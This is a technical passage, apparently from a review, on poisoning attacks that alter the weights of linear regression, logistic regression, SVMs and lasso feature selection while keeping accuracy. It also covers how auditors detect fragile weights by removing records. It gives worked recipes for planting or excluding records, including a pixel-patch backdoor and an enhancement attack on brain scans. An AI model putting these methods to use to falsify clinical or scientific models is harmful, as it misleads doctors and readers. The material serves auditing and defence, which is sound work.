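When features are correlated, the attacker can choose records that change the weights but barely change the predictions. For squared loss, A equals H⁻¹/n, where H is the Hessian from the section on near-equal accuracy. A record that is zero on every standardised feature except feature j therefore moves the weights along the j-th column of H⁻¹, the direction that changes the predictions least for a given change in weight j.

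Take the earlier regression with two standardised features and honest weights of 0.4 each, trained on 1,000 records, and leave out the constant. The attacker wants to lower the first weight to −0.1 by adding identical records:

| Correlation | Added record (feature 1, feature 2, outcome) | Copies needed | New weights | Variance explained, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3, 0, −3 | 6 | −0.10, 0.87 | 62.4%, 60.0% |
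| 0.95 | 1, 0, −1 | 54 | −0.10, 0.87 | 62.4%, 60.0% |
| 0.95 | 3, 2.85, −3 | 43 | −0.10, 0.40 | 62.4%, 37% |
| 0 | 3, 0, −3 | 62 | −0.10, 0.40 | 32%, 7% |

Six records out of about a thousand are enough to flip the weight's sign when the features are highly correlated, with the same small loss of fit as editing the weights directly. The attacker needs ten times as many records when the features are uncorrelated.

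A check on each feature separately would pass the six records, because values of 3 and 0 are unremarkable on their own. But a scatter plot of the two features would show these records far from all the others, since at a correlation of 0.95 the first feature rarely differs from 0.95 times the second by more than about one standard deviation.

The formula also holds for ridge regression if A includes the penalty. With the penalty of λ = 0.05 used earlier, the attacker needs about 17 copies instead of six.

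### Three attacks on linear regression

In the first attack Li and colleagues study, the attacker adds one record (x₀, y₀) to make a chosen coefficient as small or as large as possible. The length of this vector may not exceed the attacker's budget η. The problem is not convex, but it has an exact solution. The lowest value that coefficient i can reach is its value without the attack plus η²ξ, where ξ is the only negative eigenvalue of a matrix built from A, β₀ and η. In the one-feature example, the record (5, −5) was already almost optimal. The best record of the same length is roughly (4.9, −5.1), which gives a weight of −0.0402.

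This attack can also change the other coefficients a great deal, which someone comparing the new table with an old one might notice. The second attack therefore minimises

½ × (sum of squared changes in the other coefficients) + (λ/2) × (target coefficient)²

Here λ sets the attacker's priorities and is not a regularisation parameter. A positive λ shrinks the target coefficient, and a negative one enlarges it. This problem is harder, and Li and colleagues solve it with a sequence of semidefinite programs, which are convex optimisation problems. In their experiments, a short sequence always found the best possible record.

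Keeping the other weights unchanged can make the model predict less well, which the objective does not account for. In the table above, the record (3, 2.85, −3) changes only the first weight. Its feature values look natural because they follow the correlation between the features, but the explained variance falls from 62.4% to 37% because the second weight does not compensate. When features are collinear, an attacker must therefore choose between changing only one weight and keeping a model that predicts well.

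The third attack alters the existing records. It adds a rank-one matrix cdᵀ to X, which shifts every record along the same pattern d, by an amount c_i that varies from record to record. Changing a single entry, feature or record is a special case. Here η limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to the entries. If η reaches the smallest singular value of X, the attacker can push the coefficient as far as they like, because a change of that size can make the features perfectly collinear. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.95, this takes a root-mean-square change of 0.16 standard deviations per entry, compared with 0.71 if the features were uncorrelated.

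Li and colleagues tested the attacks on 536 records of stock-market returns from June 2009 to February 2011, using seven international indexes to predict the Istanbul exchange. They first added one record to lower the fourth coefficient, with a budget of 0.2, and then one to bring the fifth close to zero, with a budget of 0.1. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random records of the same length and kept the best. The calculated record moved the target coefficient much further than the best random one, but it also changed the sixth and seventh coefficients substantially. With the second attack and a budget of 1, they brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the rest almost unchanged.

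These budgets are large if returns are entered as fractions, as they usually are. A budget of 0.2 allows a record in which all eight markets move by 7% in a day, and a budget of 1 allows one in which they all move by 35%. A simple range check would find the 35% record.

The paper reports coefficients, objective values, iterations and run times, but not prediction error. The experiment therefore shows that one record can change a row of the table, but not whether the model would have passed an accuracy test.

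### Planting a feature

An attacker who supplies data can also add a column. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives the exact effect on a linear regression. Let e be the residuals of the regression without the new feature x_new, and let M = I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix that removes from a column everything the old features can predict. Then

β_new = x_newᵀe/(x_newᵀM x_new)

β′_old = β̂ − (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀx_new β_new

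Here, β̂ is the set of weights before the new feature is planted. The new feature gets a nonzero weight only if it helps explain the residuals. Each old weight then falls by β_new times that feature's weight in a regression predicting x_new from the old features.

Suppose a model has one standardised feature with a weight of 0.4 and explains 16% of the outcome's variance. The attacker plants a second standardised feature that correlates at 0.9 with the old one and at 0.444 with the outcome. The new feature's covariance with the residuals is 0.444 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.084, and the share of its variance that the old feature cannot predict is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The new feature's weight is therefore 0.084/0.19 = 0.44, and the old weight falls to 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.44, or about zero. The model now explains nearly 20% of the variance.

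Planting a feature never worsens the fit to the training data, because least squares could always give the new column a weight of zero. An analyst who sees the fit improve has no reason to suspect anything. The attacker needs a column that carries information about the outcome that the old features lack, and that still does so after deployment. An exact copy of an old feature would not work, because it makes the denominator zero.

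Granziol tested the formula on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using linear regression as a classifier. The attack put a small bright square in the lower right corner of some training images and labelled them as zeros, with a poison fraction of 0.1. This was a backdoor attack, meant to make the model classify any image with the square as a zero. The weights calculated from the formula matched those from full retraining almost perfectly. Accuracy on clean images fell only slowly as the share of poisoned images grew. Clean digits rarely have ink in that corner, so a large weight there hardly affects them.

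### Logistic regression

In logistic regression, the predicted risks change along with the weights, so the effect of an added record has no exact formula. The influence approximation estimates it with one step of Newton's method. With outcomes coded as 1 and 0, the gradient of the total log-loss is the sum of (p_i − y_i)x_i over the records, and it is zero at the honest weights. A new record adds (p₀ − y₀)x₀ to it. To restore the balance, the weights must move by approximately

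Δw ≈ H⁻¹x₀(y₀ − p₀)/n

The gradient and Hessian in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* lead to the same expression, with a ridge penalty included in H. It resembles the linear formula, except that the residual y₀ − p₀ always lies between −1 and 1. An attacker can add a patient with an extreme outcome to a linear regression's training data, but in logistic regression they can only assign the patient to the wrong class. To gain more influence, they need unusual features or more records.

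Suppose a model has two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, a weight of 0.3 on each, and 1,000 patients, most of whom have a risk near 50%. The attacker adds patients who are three standard deviations above average on the first feature, average on the second, and recorded as healthy. Lowering the first weight to −0.1 takes seven or eight of them. The approximation gives four or five, at about 0.09 per patient. It is reliable for one record but exaggerates the effect of several similar ones, because each added patient lowers the predicted risk for the next, from 71% at the start to 43% at the end.

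The first feature's odds ratio falls from 1.35 to 0.90, and the second's rises to nearly 2. Average log-loss on the honest patients rises by only about 0.002.

Some targets are much harder to reach than others. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that halving all the target weights leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces the amount of poison needed to reach them. A short calculation shows why. At the target weights t, the poisoned records must cancel the gradient of the genuine ones. A planted patient recorded as sick, with a score of z under the target weights, contributes z/(1 + e^z) in the direction of t. This is never more than 0.28, because a sick patient with a high score already fits the model and contributes almost nothing. The same limit holds for patients recorded as healthy. Records that shrink the weights have no such limit,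 since a patient with the wrong outcome contributes more as their score becomes more extreme.

Consider a model with one standardised, normally distributed feature, trained on 1,000 patients, whose weight is 1 before the attack. Doubling that weight takes at least 690 planted patient records, however unusual they are. Halving it takes 36, half of them at +3 standard deviations recorded as healthy and half at −3 recorded as sick. Poisoning is therefore a practical way to make a risk factor look weaker, but it works poorly for making all the effects look stronger. The limit on increases applies to the weights as a whole, so the attacker can still enlarge one weight while shrinking another, as in the two-feature example.

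Published tests only partly cover how changes to training data can alter logistic regression weights. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* reports that Mei and Zhu invented target weights for one spam dataset and found poisoned data that led training close to them, but did not prove that their attack was the best possible. It also describes attacks by Suya and colleagues (2021) that converge to any attainable target, along with a lower bound on the number of records needed. The attack by Koyuncu and colleagues, which hides entries in the data, is the clearest demonstration here that an attacker can nearly erase a logistic weight with little loss of accuracy.

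Poisoning can also change the weights through the analyst's choice of penalty. The same paper reports that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2021) attacked logistic regressions in which the analyst tunes the penalty to the data. As the number of poisoned records grew, tuning selected a stronger penalty, which pushed all the weights towards zero. The attack aimed to damage predictions, but it would also have made the effects in the table look weaker.

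### Linear SVMs

In a linear SVM, many records have no effect on the weights. At the optimum, with outcomes coded as +1 and −1,

2λw = (1/n) Σ α_i y_i x_i

The number α_i is 0 for a record beyond the margin on its correct side, 1 for a record inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and somewhere between 0 and 1 for a record exactly on the margin. A planted record can therefore change the weights only if it lies on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary. Its influence is also limited because α_i cannot exceed 1.

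Honest records beyond the margin do not prevent this kind of attack either. In the invented dataset used earlier, sick patients have feature values of (2, 1) or (1, 2), and healthy patients have the same values with minus signs. A lightly penalised SVM learns the weights (⅓, ⅓). If the attacker adds one sick patient at (0.5, −1) and one healthy patient at (−0.5, 1), both fall on the wrong side of the original boundary, and retraining changes the weights to (1.5, −0.25) to classify them correctly. The second feature now seems to protect against the disease, even though every honest patient is still classified correctly with a hinge loss of zero.

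Two planted patients are enough to change the weights this way in a dataset of 1,000 genuine patients if λ is below about 0.0006. With a stronger penalty, the SVM would misclassify the two patients instead of fitting them with such large weights, and the attacker would need to plant more. The example is also unusually favourable to the attacker because the classes are completely separate. Where classes overlap, the genuine records inside the margin counteract the planted ones.

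Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used these conditions to raise an SVM's error. Their method copies a training record, flips its label, and then moves its features in small steps, following the gradient of the hinge loss on a separate set of records. If the record drifts beyond the margin, it stops affecting the model and the search stalls. They trained linear SVMs on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. A copied 7 labeled as a 1 gradually came to look like a 1 as its lower part straightened. The experiment is evidence that one record can greatly influence a model trained on a small set, but not that the influence can stay hidden, because such a large loss of accuracy would alert most users.

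### Poisoning feature selection

Many analysts use the lasso to select features, and readers often take the features it keeps as the important ones. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the other two. All three were linear regressions used to classify PDF files as harmless or malware. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. The researchers trained each model on 300 files and tested it on 5,000 others.

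They measured the damage to feature selection with Kuncheva's stability index. If r features appear in both of two lists of k features, chosen from d in all, the index is

(rd − k²)/(k(d − k))

The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for lists that overlap no more than they would by chance. Two lists of the top 30 of 114 keywords would share about eight by chance. The lasso's index fell close to zero when less than 5% of the samples, or about 15 files, were poisoned. Ridge regression was less affected, possibly because it spreads weight over more features, so each record has less effect on the ranking. Attacks designed on a separate sample of 300 files worked about as well as those designed on the actual training data.

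Xiao and colleagues aimed to raise the classification error, and with 20% poisoning the lasso's error rose from 2% to 20%. The attack therefore did not preserve accuracy, and a routine test would have exposed it at that level of poisoning. They conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but their experiment supports a weaker claim, because making the list of selected features random is easier than putting a chosen feature on it. Their framework describes an attacker who makes small, deliberate changes to the selected features, but they did not test one.

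Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, describe an attack on chosen features. The attacker alters the outcomes, the feature values or both to suppress some coefficients, promote others and keep the rest unchanged. Because the lasso's penalty is not differentiable at zero, the researchers replace it with a smooth approximation and use gradient descent to improve the altered data.

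In one test, a lasso model predicted the octane rating of 60 gasoline samples from how they absorb light at 401 wavelengths. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths and gave weight to two that the lasso had ignored. In another test, a version of the lasso that selects whole locations predicted temperature in Brazil from measurements at 403 ocean locations. Without the attack, the model gave the most weight to a patch of ocean near the Brazilian coast. The attack moved that weight to a different location.

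The attack reduced the share of variance explained on test data from 97.9% to 69.4% for octane and from 55% to 37% for Brazil. Its objective contains no term for accuracy, so these drops do not show that an attack must reduce accuracy to mislead feature selection. Neighbouring wavelengths in the gasoline data are very highly correlated, so an attacker who wanted to preserve the predictions could have tried to move weight from one wavelength to the next.

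Adding an irrelevant feature to a model is easier than replacing an important one. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) suggest that a drug company might do this to imply that some factor contributes to a disease its medicine treats. Their attack adds k identical records, each with a value of 1 for the chosen feature, 0 for all the others, and an outcome of 1.

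The lasso's optimality conditions determine how many planted records it takes to give a feature a nonzero weight. In this version of the lasso, a feature has zero weight as long as c_j, the sum of its values times the residuals, is between −λ and λ. Planting k records adds k to this sum, so the feature enters the model once c_j + k exceeds λ. The experiment on predicting lung cancer from 187 smokers' gene data used λ = 9.35. A gene unrelated to the residuals (c_j = 0) would need ten planted records, while a gene with c_j = 8 would need only two.

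The new weight is tiny at first. For the gene that needs ten records, it is about 0.65/197, or 0.003, so the predictions barely change. Someone who looks at the size of the weights would dismiss this gene, but it would still appear beside the real ones in a list of selected genes.

The attacker needs fewer records when targeting a gene whose c_j is already close to λ, but finding such a gene requires access to the data. Deng and colleagues prove that, for some normally distributed data, the lasso resists attackers who know only the distribution but not attackers who can see the records. On the smokers' data and a similar dataset about heart disease, attackers who saw half of the patients' records could not identify the most vulnerable gene. On handwritten digits, which are less noisy, the number of records needed fell much faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

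## Changing the weights by removing records

An attacker can also reverse a weight by leaving out genuine records. The remaining records are all true, so comparing them with the original patient files won't reveal any forgery. Analysts also have many ordinary reasons to exclude people, such as a missed follow-up visit or an implausible measurement. An auditor checking how much a published weight depends on a few people does the same calculation as an attacker choosing whom to exclude. The auditor's task is harder, because calling the weight robust requires showing that no small set of exclusions would reverse it, while the attacker only has to find one that does.

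For a single weight in linear regression, the effect of a removal has an exact formula. Let x̃ be the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict, and let r be a record's residual. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that if x̃ stays fixed, removing a set S of records lowers the weight by

(sum of x̃r over the removed records)/(sum of x̃² over the remaining records)

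The numerator is large when the removed records have both an unusual feature value and an outcome far from the model's prediction. Removing records also shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect.

Suppose a linear model is fitted to 100 records with one feature, which is standardised so that its squared values add up to 100, and the feature's weight is 0.2. Three of the records have a feature value of 3 and an outcome of 2.6, which is 2 above the prediction. Removing them lowers the weight by 18/(100 − 27), or about 0.25, to about −0.05.

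### Ranking records by influence

Trying every combination is rarely possible. With 400 records there are more than a billion ways to remove four, and at one second per refit they would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replace the search with a ranking:

1. Fit the model to all the records.
2. Calculate each record's influence, the rate at which the weight changes as the record counts for slightly less in the fit. In linear regression this is x̃r divided by the sum of x̃² over *all* the records.
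3. Sort the records by influence, starting with those that do most to support the current sign.
4. Go down the list, adding up the influences, until the total exceeds the size of the weight.
5. Remove those records and refit the model.

Steps 2 and 4 are approximate because they ignore the shrinking denominator. In the example above, the three records have a total influence of 18/100, so the predicted weight is 0.02, which is still positive, but refitting gives the true value of −0.05. A sign change on refitting proves that the weight is fragile, however rough the ranking was, but if the sign doesn't change, removing a different set of records may still change it.

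Broderick and colleagues applied the method to published economic studies. The rows below all come from linear regressions, and in each one the refit confirmed the reversal:

| Study and effect | Records | Original estimate | Records removed | Estimate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, household profit | 16,561 | −4.55 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, household profit | about 1,000 | −0.34 | 16 | 0.02 |
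| Medicaid lottery in Oregon, health not poor | about 23,000 | 0.029 | 156 | −0.001 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, spending of ineligible households | about 4,300 | 21.5 | 30 | −0.6 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, spending of poor households | about 10,500 | 33.9 | 697 | −2.6 |

In the first study, the original estimate was well within its margin of error, so a reversed sign alone means little. But removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. A lender who wanted to advertise microcredit could have reported that as a statistically significant benefit. The original Medicaid result was highly significant, and removing 224 people, just under 1%, produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The result for poor households was much harder to reverse, requiring the removal of 6.6% of the records.

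### What happens to the predictions

Broderick and colleagues report estimates, standard errors and numbers of records removed. They do not report predictive accuracy, but their figures suggest it would barely have changed. In the Mexican microcredit study, the original estimate and its standard error imply that access to credit explains about 0.004% of the variance in profit, so the model had almost no predictive accuracy to lose.

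More generally, their theory implies that removing 1% of the records can reverse a feature's weight only if the feature explains less than about 1% of the variance that the other features leave unexplained. This assumes that the ranking is accurate and the residuals are equally scattered at every value of the feature. An accuracy test will usually not detect a contribution that small.

Collinearity helps the attacker here too. The earlier regression had 1,000 records, two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, and honest weights of 0.4. If the features and residuals are normally distributed, removing the best-chosen 8% of the records reduces the first weight to zero and raises the second to 0.78. The share of variance explained on the full data falls only from 62.4% to 60.8%. If the features were uncorrelated, the attacker would have to remove about 22% of the records to zero the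 first weight, and the share of variance explained would fall from 32% to 16%.

Even in the collinear case, removing records is less effective than forging them. In the previous section, six planted records were enough to push the first weight below zero. Doing the same by removal takes about 80 records, because an attacker can invent a record that contradicts the model far more strongly than any real record supports it.

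### Logistic regression and linear SVMs

The ranking extends to logistic regression in principle, since Broderick and colleagues include maximum-likelihood estimates among the methods it covers. The influence of removing a patient is the earlier expression for adding one, with the sign reversed. But their worked examples are linear regressions, instrumental-variables regressions (a related method for estimating causal effects) and a Bayesian model, and most later work on the problem covers only linear regression.

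Suppose a logistic regression predicts stroke from a single yes-or-no feature, whether the patient takes a drug. If 30 of 500 patients on the drug have a stroke, compared with 20 of 500 patients not on it, the drug's odds ratio is (30/470)/(20/480), or 1.53. Excluding 11 of the 30 patients who had a stroke on the drug lowers the odds ratio to 0.97, which makes the weight negative. Excluding 16 lowers the odds ratio to 0.71. Each exclusion has a slightly larger effect than the last, but the influence ranking counts each one as lowering the weight by 1/30, so it gives 13 as the number needed to reverse the sign.

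With a 50% cut-off, neither the original nor the altered model predicts a stroke for anyone, so both classify 95% of the original 1,000 patients correctly. Excluding 11 records raises the average log-loss on those patients by less than 0.003. A hospital that tested the altered model on complete data would see almost no difference in performance, although the drug now appears slightly protective.

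The ranking requires a smooth loss, so it does not apply directly to a linear SVM. An attacker would have to choose among the records that affect the weights, which are those on the margin, inside it, or misclassified, and refit after each attempt.

### Where the ranking fails

The ranking works well when the influential records don't mask one another's influence. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They regressed the height of shrubs from a Panamanian rainforest on dark respiration, the rate at which leaves use oxygen without light. Removing two records (0.36% of the data) changed the slope from 0.0249 to −0.014 according to the paper's text, or to −0.0038 according to its results table. The sign reversed in either case, and every method they tried found the two records.

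Ranking records by influence score fails on other arrangements of the data. In one simulation, 1,000 records follow a line with a slope of −1, and a single record lies at one million on both axes. That record pulls the fitted slope to almost +1. Because the fitted line passes nearly through the outlier, the outlier's residual and influence score are both close to zero. The ranking therefore selects an ordinary record for removal, and the slope stays near +1. In the exact formula, the outlier contributes little to the numerator but nearly all of the denominator.

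Groups of outliers cause a related problem that statisticians call masking. Huang and colleagues added ten distant records to 1,000 others, which changed the slope from about −1 to about 0.5. Removing any one of the ten has little effect because the other nine remain, so the individual scores understate the group's effect. Eight of the ten ranked highest along with two ordinary records, and refitting without them still gave a slope of 0.28.

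The same thing happens in real data. Across 65,539 mouse brain cells, the activity of one gene rises with that of another, with a slope of 0.536. Removing 172 cells, 0.26% of the total, makes the slope slightly negative. Removing the 656 cells selected by the ranking leaves a slope of 0.355. In a sample of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, removing three houses with swimming pools changes whether pool area appears to raise or lower the price, and the ranking missed at least one of them. An auditor relying on the ranking would have called both results robust to the loss of 1% of the data.

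A greedy search does better. It drops the record whose removal changes the weight most, refits the model, and repeats. The version that calculates the effect of each single removal exactly passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It took about 75 seconds on 75,000 simulated records with 50 features, compared with 0.03 seconds for the ranking. Huang and colleagues also recommend plotting the data, since a scatter plot would have shown the outliers immediately.

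Greedy search can still miss the most influential set of records. In a five-point example from Konrad and Kuschnig, the aim is to remove the three points that together have the most influence. The most influential single point is not one of those three, but a greedy search removes it first and can never put it back.

### Exact answers and provable bounds

The greedy search and the ranking can show that a weight is fragile, but they can't show that it is robust. Researchers have sometimes overlooked this. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) re-examined a study of incarceration after the end of racial segregation laws in the American South, with 504 records and 48 features. The study had used the ranking and reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less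 than 6%. For a study of whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, they lowered the reported share from 5% to about 3%.

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, let the auditor remove fractions of records. They prove that, under a standard conjecture in computer science, the worst-case time to find an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of records matters less. If the auditor fixes the final weights in advance, finding the least data to remove is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But the auditor doesn't know the final weights, and the number of candidates to try multiplies with every added feature.

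Their practical algorithms therefore suit only very small models. The researchers tested them on the Boston Housing data by predicting house values from each pair of features. For most pairs, the upper and lower bounds on how much data must be removed to flip a weight's sign were within a factor of two of each other. Some signs stayed the same even with half the dataset removed, while others were fragile although the greedy search had suggested they were stable.

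Freund and Hopkins gave the problem to commercial optimisation software. It can find small sets to remove in regressions with hundreds of features, but it rarely proves a useful minimum size for such a set when there are more than two or three features. For a single yes-or-no feature, such as treatment or control, they have a fast exact method that handles millions of records. The weight is then the difference between two group averages, so the best records to remove are always the highest outcomes in one group and the lowest in the other, and the program only has to find how many to take from each. This method gave exact answers for all seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues had studied.

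Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, subtitled "To Singularity and Beyond", extended provable minimums to hundreds of features. Their method separates the sum of the individual influences, which is easy to maximise, from the error that this sum ignores, and calculates a limit on how large the error can be. One-hot columns need special treatment because removing every record in a rare category leaves its column with nothing but zeros, and the regression no longer has a unique solution. The program runs on a single processor core with up to about 30,000 records and 1,000 features. These are some of its results for reversing a sign:

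| Regression | Records | Features | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and autocracy | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, third period | 4,191 | 18 | 26 | 20 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, third period | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |

The second row gives the exact number. In the other rows, the true number lies between the values in the last two columns. For the growth study, an auditor can be certain that no 28 countries' yearly records decide the result, but can't rule out that 30 do.

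Konrad and Kuschnig's own algorithm finds the best set of a given size exactly, provided x̃ stays fixed. It starts with a guess η at the achievable change, gives each record a score of x̃r + ηx̃², and selects the records with the highest scores. It then calculates the change that removing them would cause, uses this as the new η, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The second term raises the scores of records that help fix the slope of the line, an effect the influence ranking ignores. In a model with several features, x̃ changes a little when records are removed, so the user still has to refit the whole model to confirm the result.

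### What a fragile weight means

A weight that depends on a few records may simply be a weak effect in noisy data. Broderick and colleagues show that fragility depends mainly on the ratio of the weight to the noise, which is roughly the standard error times the square root of the number of records. The Medicaid estimate in the first table is 5.8 standard errors from zero and the estimate for poor households is 7.6, so both are highly significant. Dividing these figures by the square root of the sample size gives weight-to-noise ratios of 0.038 and 0.074, which largely explains why reversing the first estimate took 0.67% of the records and reversing the second took 6.6%.

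A weight's standard error does not show how far an attacker could move the weight by removing a few chosen records. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of removing the most influential 1% of records does not. Suppose the noise is 1 and the influence scores follow a normal distribution. Removing 1% of the records can then move the weight by about 0.027, whether there are a thousand records or a million. With 100,000 records, a weight of 0.02 would be more than six standard errors from zero, and someone could still reverse its sign by removing 1% of them. Standard errors describe the effect of random sampling, whereas an attacker chooses which records to remove. Leaving out 15 Mexican households at random would typically have moved the microcredit estimate by about 0.2, but leaving out the chosen 15 moved it by 11.6.

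Heavy tails and outliers do not fully explain the fragility either. Broderick and colleagues found estimates with fragile signs in simulated data with a correct model and no outliers. The researchers who ran the cash-transfer study had already discarded ineligible households with extreme spending, yet the results for the remaining ineligible households were the fragile ones. A Bayesian model built to accommodate the heavy tails of household profit was also fragile when fitted to all seven microcredit trials. Removing 74 households, 0.21% of the total, reversed its estimate of how microcredit affects the size of positive profits. Moitra and Rohatgi add that outliers are not the same as influential records, since removing an outlier that contradicts a conclusion only strengthens that conclusion.

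Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding them. Freund and Hopkins point out that a small influential set can also reflect a real finding, if a treatment works only for a small part of the population. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) works out how much influence the most influential set in a linear regression would have by chance, so that an analyst can test whether the observed influence is excessive.

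This audit can neither establish tampering nor rule it out. A fragile weight shows only that excluding a few records could have produced a different sign. A weight can also pass after tampering, because the audit examines only the records that remain and an attacker can remove more than the minimum. The auditor needs the excluded records in order to put them back and refit the model.

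## Evidence from biomedical data and from human readers

The attacks described so far matter most if they work on patient data and mislead doctors or other reviewers. A direct test would change the weights of a logistic regression or linear SVM trained on patient data, keep its accuracy nearly constant, and show the altered weights to clinicians. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment. Some studies attack models of patient data but measure only the effect on the model's output. Others show people misleading explanations or biased models, but as rules or highlighted images instead of weights.

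### Enhancement attacks on brain scans

Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023) report the closest experiment on biomedical data in *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*. They imagine an "enhancement attack", in which a researcher or start-up alters a dataset so that a classifier seems to work, then publishes the altered data with the code. Anyone who reruns the analysis gets the same impressive result.

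The biomedical data are brain scans of 245 people at rest: 117 with no diagnosis, 46 with schizophrenia, 44 with bipolar disorder and 38 with ADHD. Each person has 35,778 features, one for each pair of 268 brain regions, measuring how closely the activity of the two regions rose and fell together. The classifiers had to assign each person to one of the four groups. On the original data, they were right about 50% of the time, barely better than the 47.8% they would get by labeling everyone "no diagnosis".

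With two classes and a linear classifier, the attack works like this:

1. Split the records into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train the classifier on the rest, which gives weights w.
3. Move each record in the part set aside a short distance along w, towards its correct class. A record x becomes x + εw if its class is +1 and x − εw if its class is −1.
4. Repeat until every record has moved once.

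Each move changes the score by ε‖w‖² in the right direction, which is the largest change possible for a move of that length. The training sets overlap heavily, so w is similar each time. The moves therefore point in similar directions, and a newly trained model learns them.

Accuracy rose to 99% for the linear SVM, the logistic regression and a small neural network, and the altered features correlated at 0.99 with the originals. Data altered for one kind of model also raised the accuracy of the other two. In a second dataset of 1,126 people, accuracy in predicting self-reported sex rose from 79.1% to 100% for logistic regression and from 79.4% to 100% for the SVM.

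Such small changes are enough because there are so many features. Suppose two equally common classes do not differ and the features are independent. The attacker moves every feature by 0.05 standard deviations, up for one class and down for the other, so each altered feature still has a correlation above 0.99 with the original. With 35,778 features, their sum moves in each direction by 0.05 × √35,778, or 9.5, times its own standard deviation, and the classes no longer overlap. With 12 features, the sum moves by only 0.17 standard deviations, and the best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 57%. The exact figures would differ for real brain connections, which are far from independent, but an attacker would have to make much more visible changes to get the same gain from a risk score with a dozen inputs.

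This attack differs from those in the earlier sections because it roughly doubles accuracy instead of leaving it unchanged. Rosenblatt and colleagues report accuracy and the similarity of the data, but not what happened to the weights. Moving records along w strengthens a pattern that w already contains, so a map of the new weights would probably look much like the old one. Neuroscientists would take the new map more seriously, though, because they are much more likely to interpret the weights of a classifier that is right 99% of the time than those of one that barely beats chance.

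Someone with the same control over the data could also change the weights and leave accuracy alone. Suppose both classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and let m be the difference between their averages. With enough data, logistic regression learns

w = Σ⁻¹m

and its accuracy depends only on wᵀΣw. To produce target weights t, the attacker shifts all the records in each class by a fixed amount, so that the difference between the averages becomes Σt. If tᵀΣt equals wᵀΣw, accuracy does not change at all.

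When features are collinear, the shift in the data needed to change the weights can be tiny. Suppose two features have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.95 within each class, and weights of 0.4 each before the attack. The model is right about 65% of the time, as is a model with weights of −0.10 and 0.88. To produce the second set of weights, the attacker lowers the first feature by 0.02 standard deviations and raises the second by 0.005 in every sick patient, and does the reverse in every healthy one. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not try this on their scans, but their experiment makes it plausible that nobody would notice changes of that size.

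They tried to make one kind of model look better than another. For each record, they took the direction that most helped the neural network and removed the part that also helped logistic regression. In one run the network reached 77.0% while logistic regression reached 62.3%, although the two had performed equally well on the original data. The largest gap was 17 percentage points. Rudin's rule against deploying a black box applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so a company that did not want to publish any weights could use data like these to claim an exemption.

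Brain data can support conflicting interpretations without any attack. In *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of selecting a subset of brain connections and treating it as the one network that represents a trait. They found that different sets of connections could predict the same outcomes while suggesting different biological explanations. A dishonest researcher could therefore choose among several predictive networks without altering the scans.

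### Altering one patient's record

Karikari attacked logistic regressions for heart disease and stroke and a random forest for diabetes. The attack on the logistic regressions searched for clinically plausible changes to a patient's recorded values that would flip the predicted class. Karikari then compared the SHAP explanations before and after the attack. Successful attacks relied on features that are easy to change, which were not necessarily the model's most important features.

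The diabetes example from the first section shows what such an attack does to a linear explanation. If someone records the 60-year-old's glucose as 6.9 instead of 6.0, the score rises from −0.8 to 0.01 and the predicted class flips. Glucose's contribution rises from 0.45 to 1.26, which accounts for the whole change in the score, while age still contributes 0.30. A clinician who saw this explanation would correctly understand how the model computed the score but would be misled about the patient.

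Karikari found that attacks could change which feature clinicians see as most important, but illustrated this with the random forest, not the logistic regressions. Adversarial training, which retrains a model on attacked records with their correct labels, stopped all the tested attacks on all three models. It protects a logistic regression by changing the weights, so a hospital that adopts it should expect the model's odds ratios to change. Clipping extreme inputs protected the logistic regressions only against attacks that pushed a value to its permitted limit.

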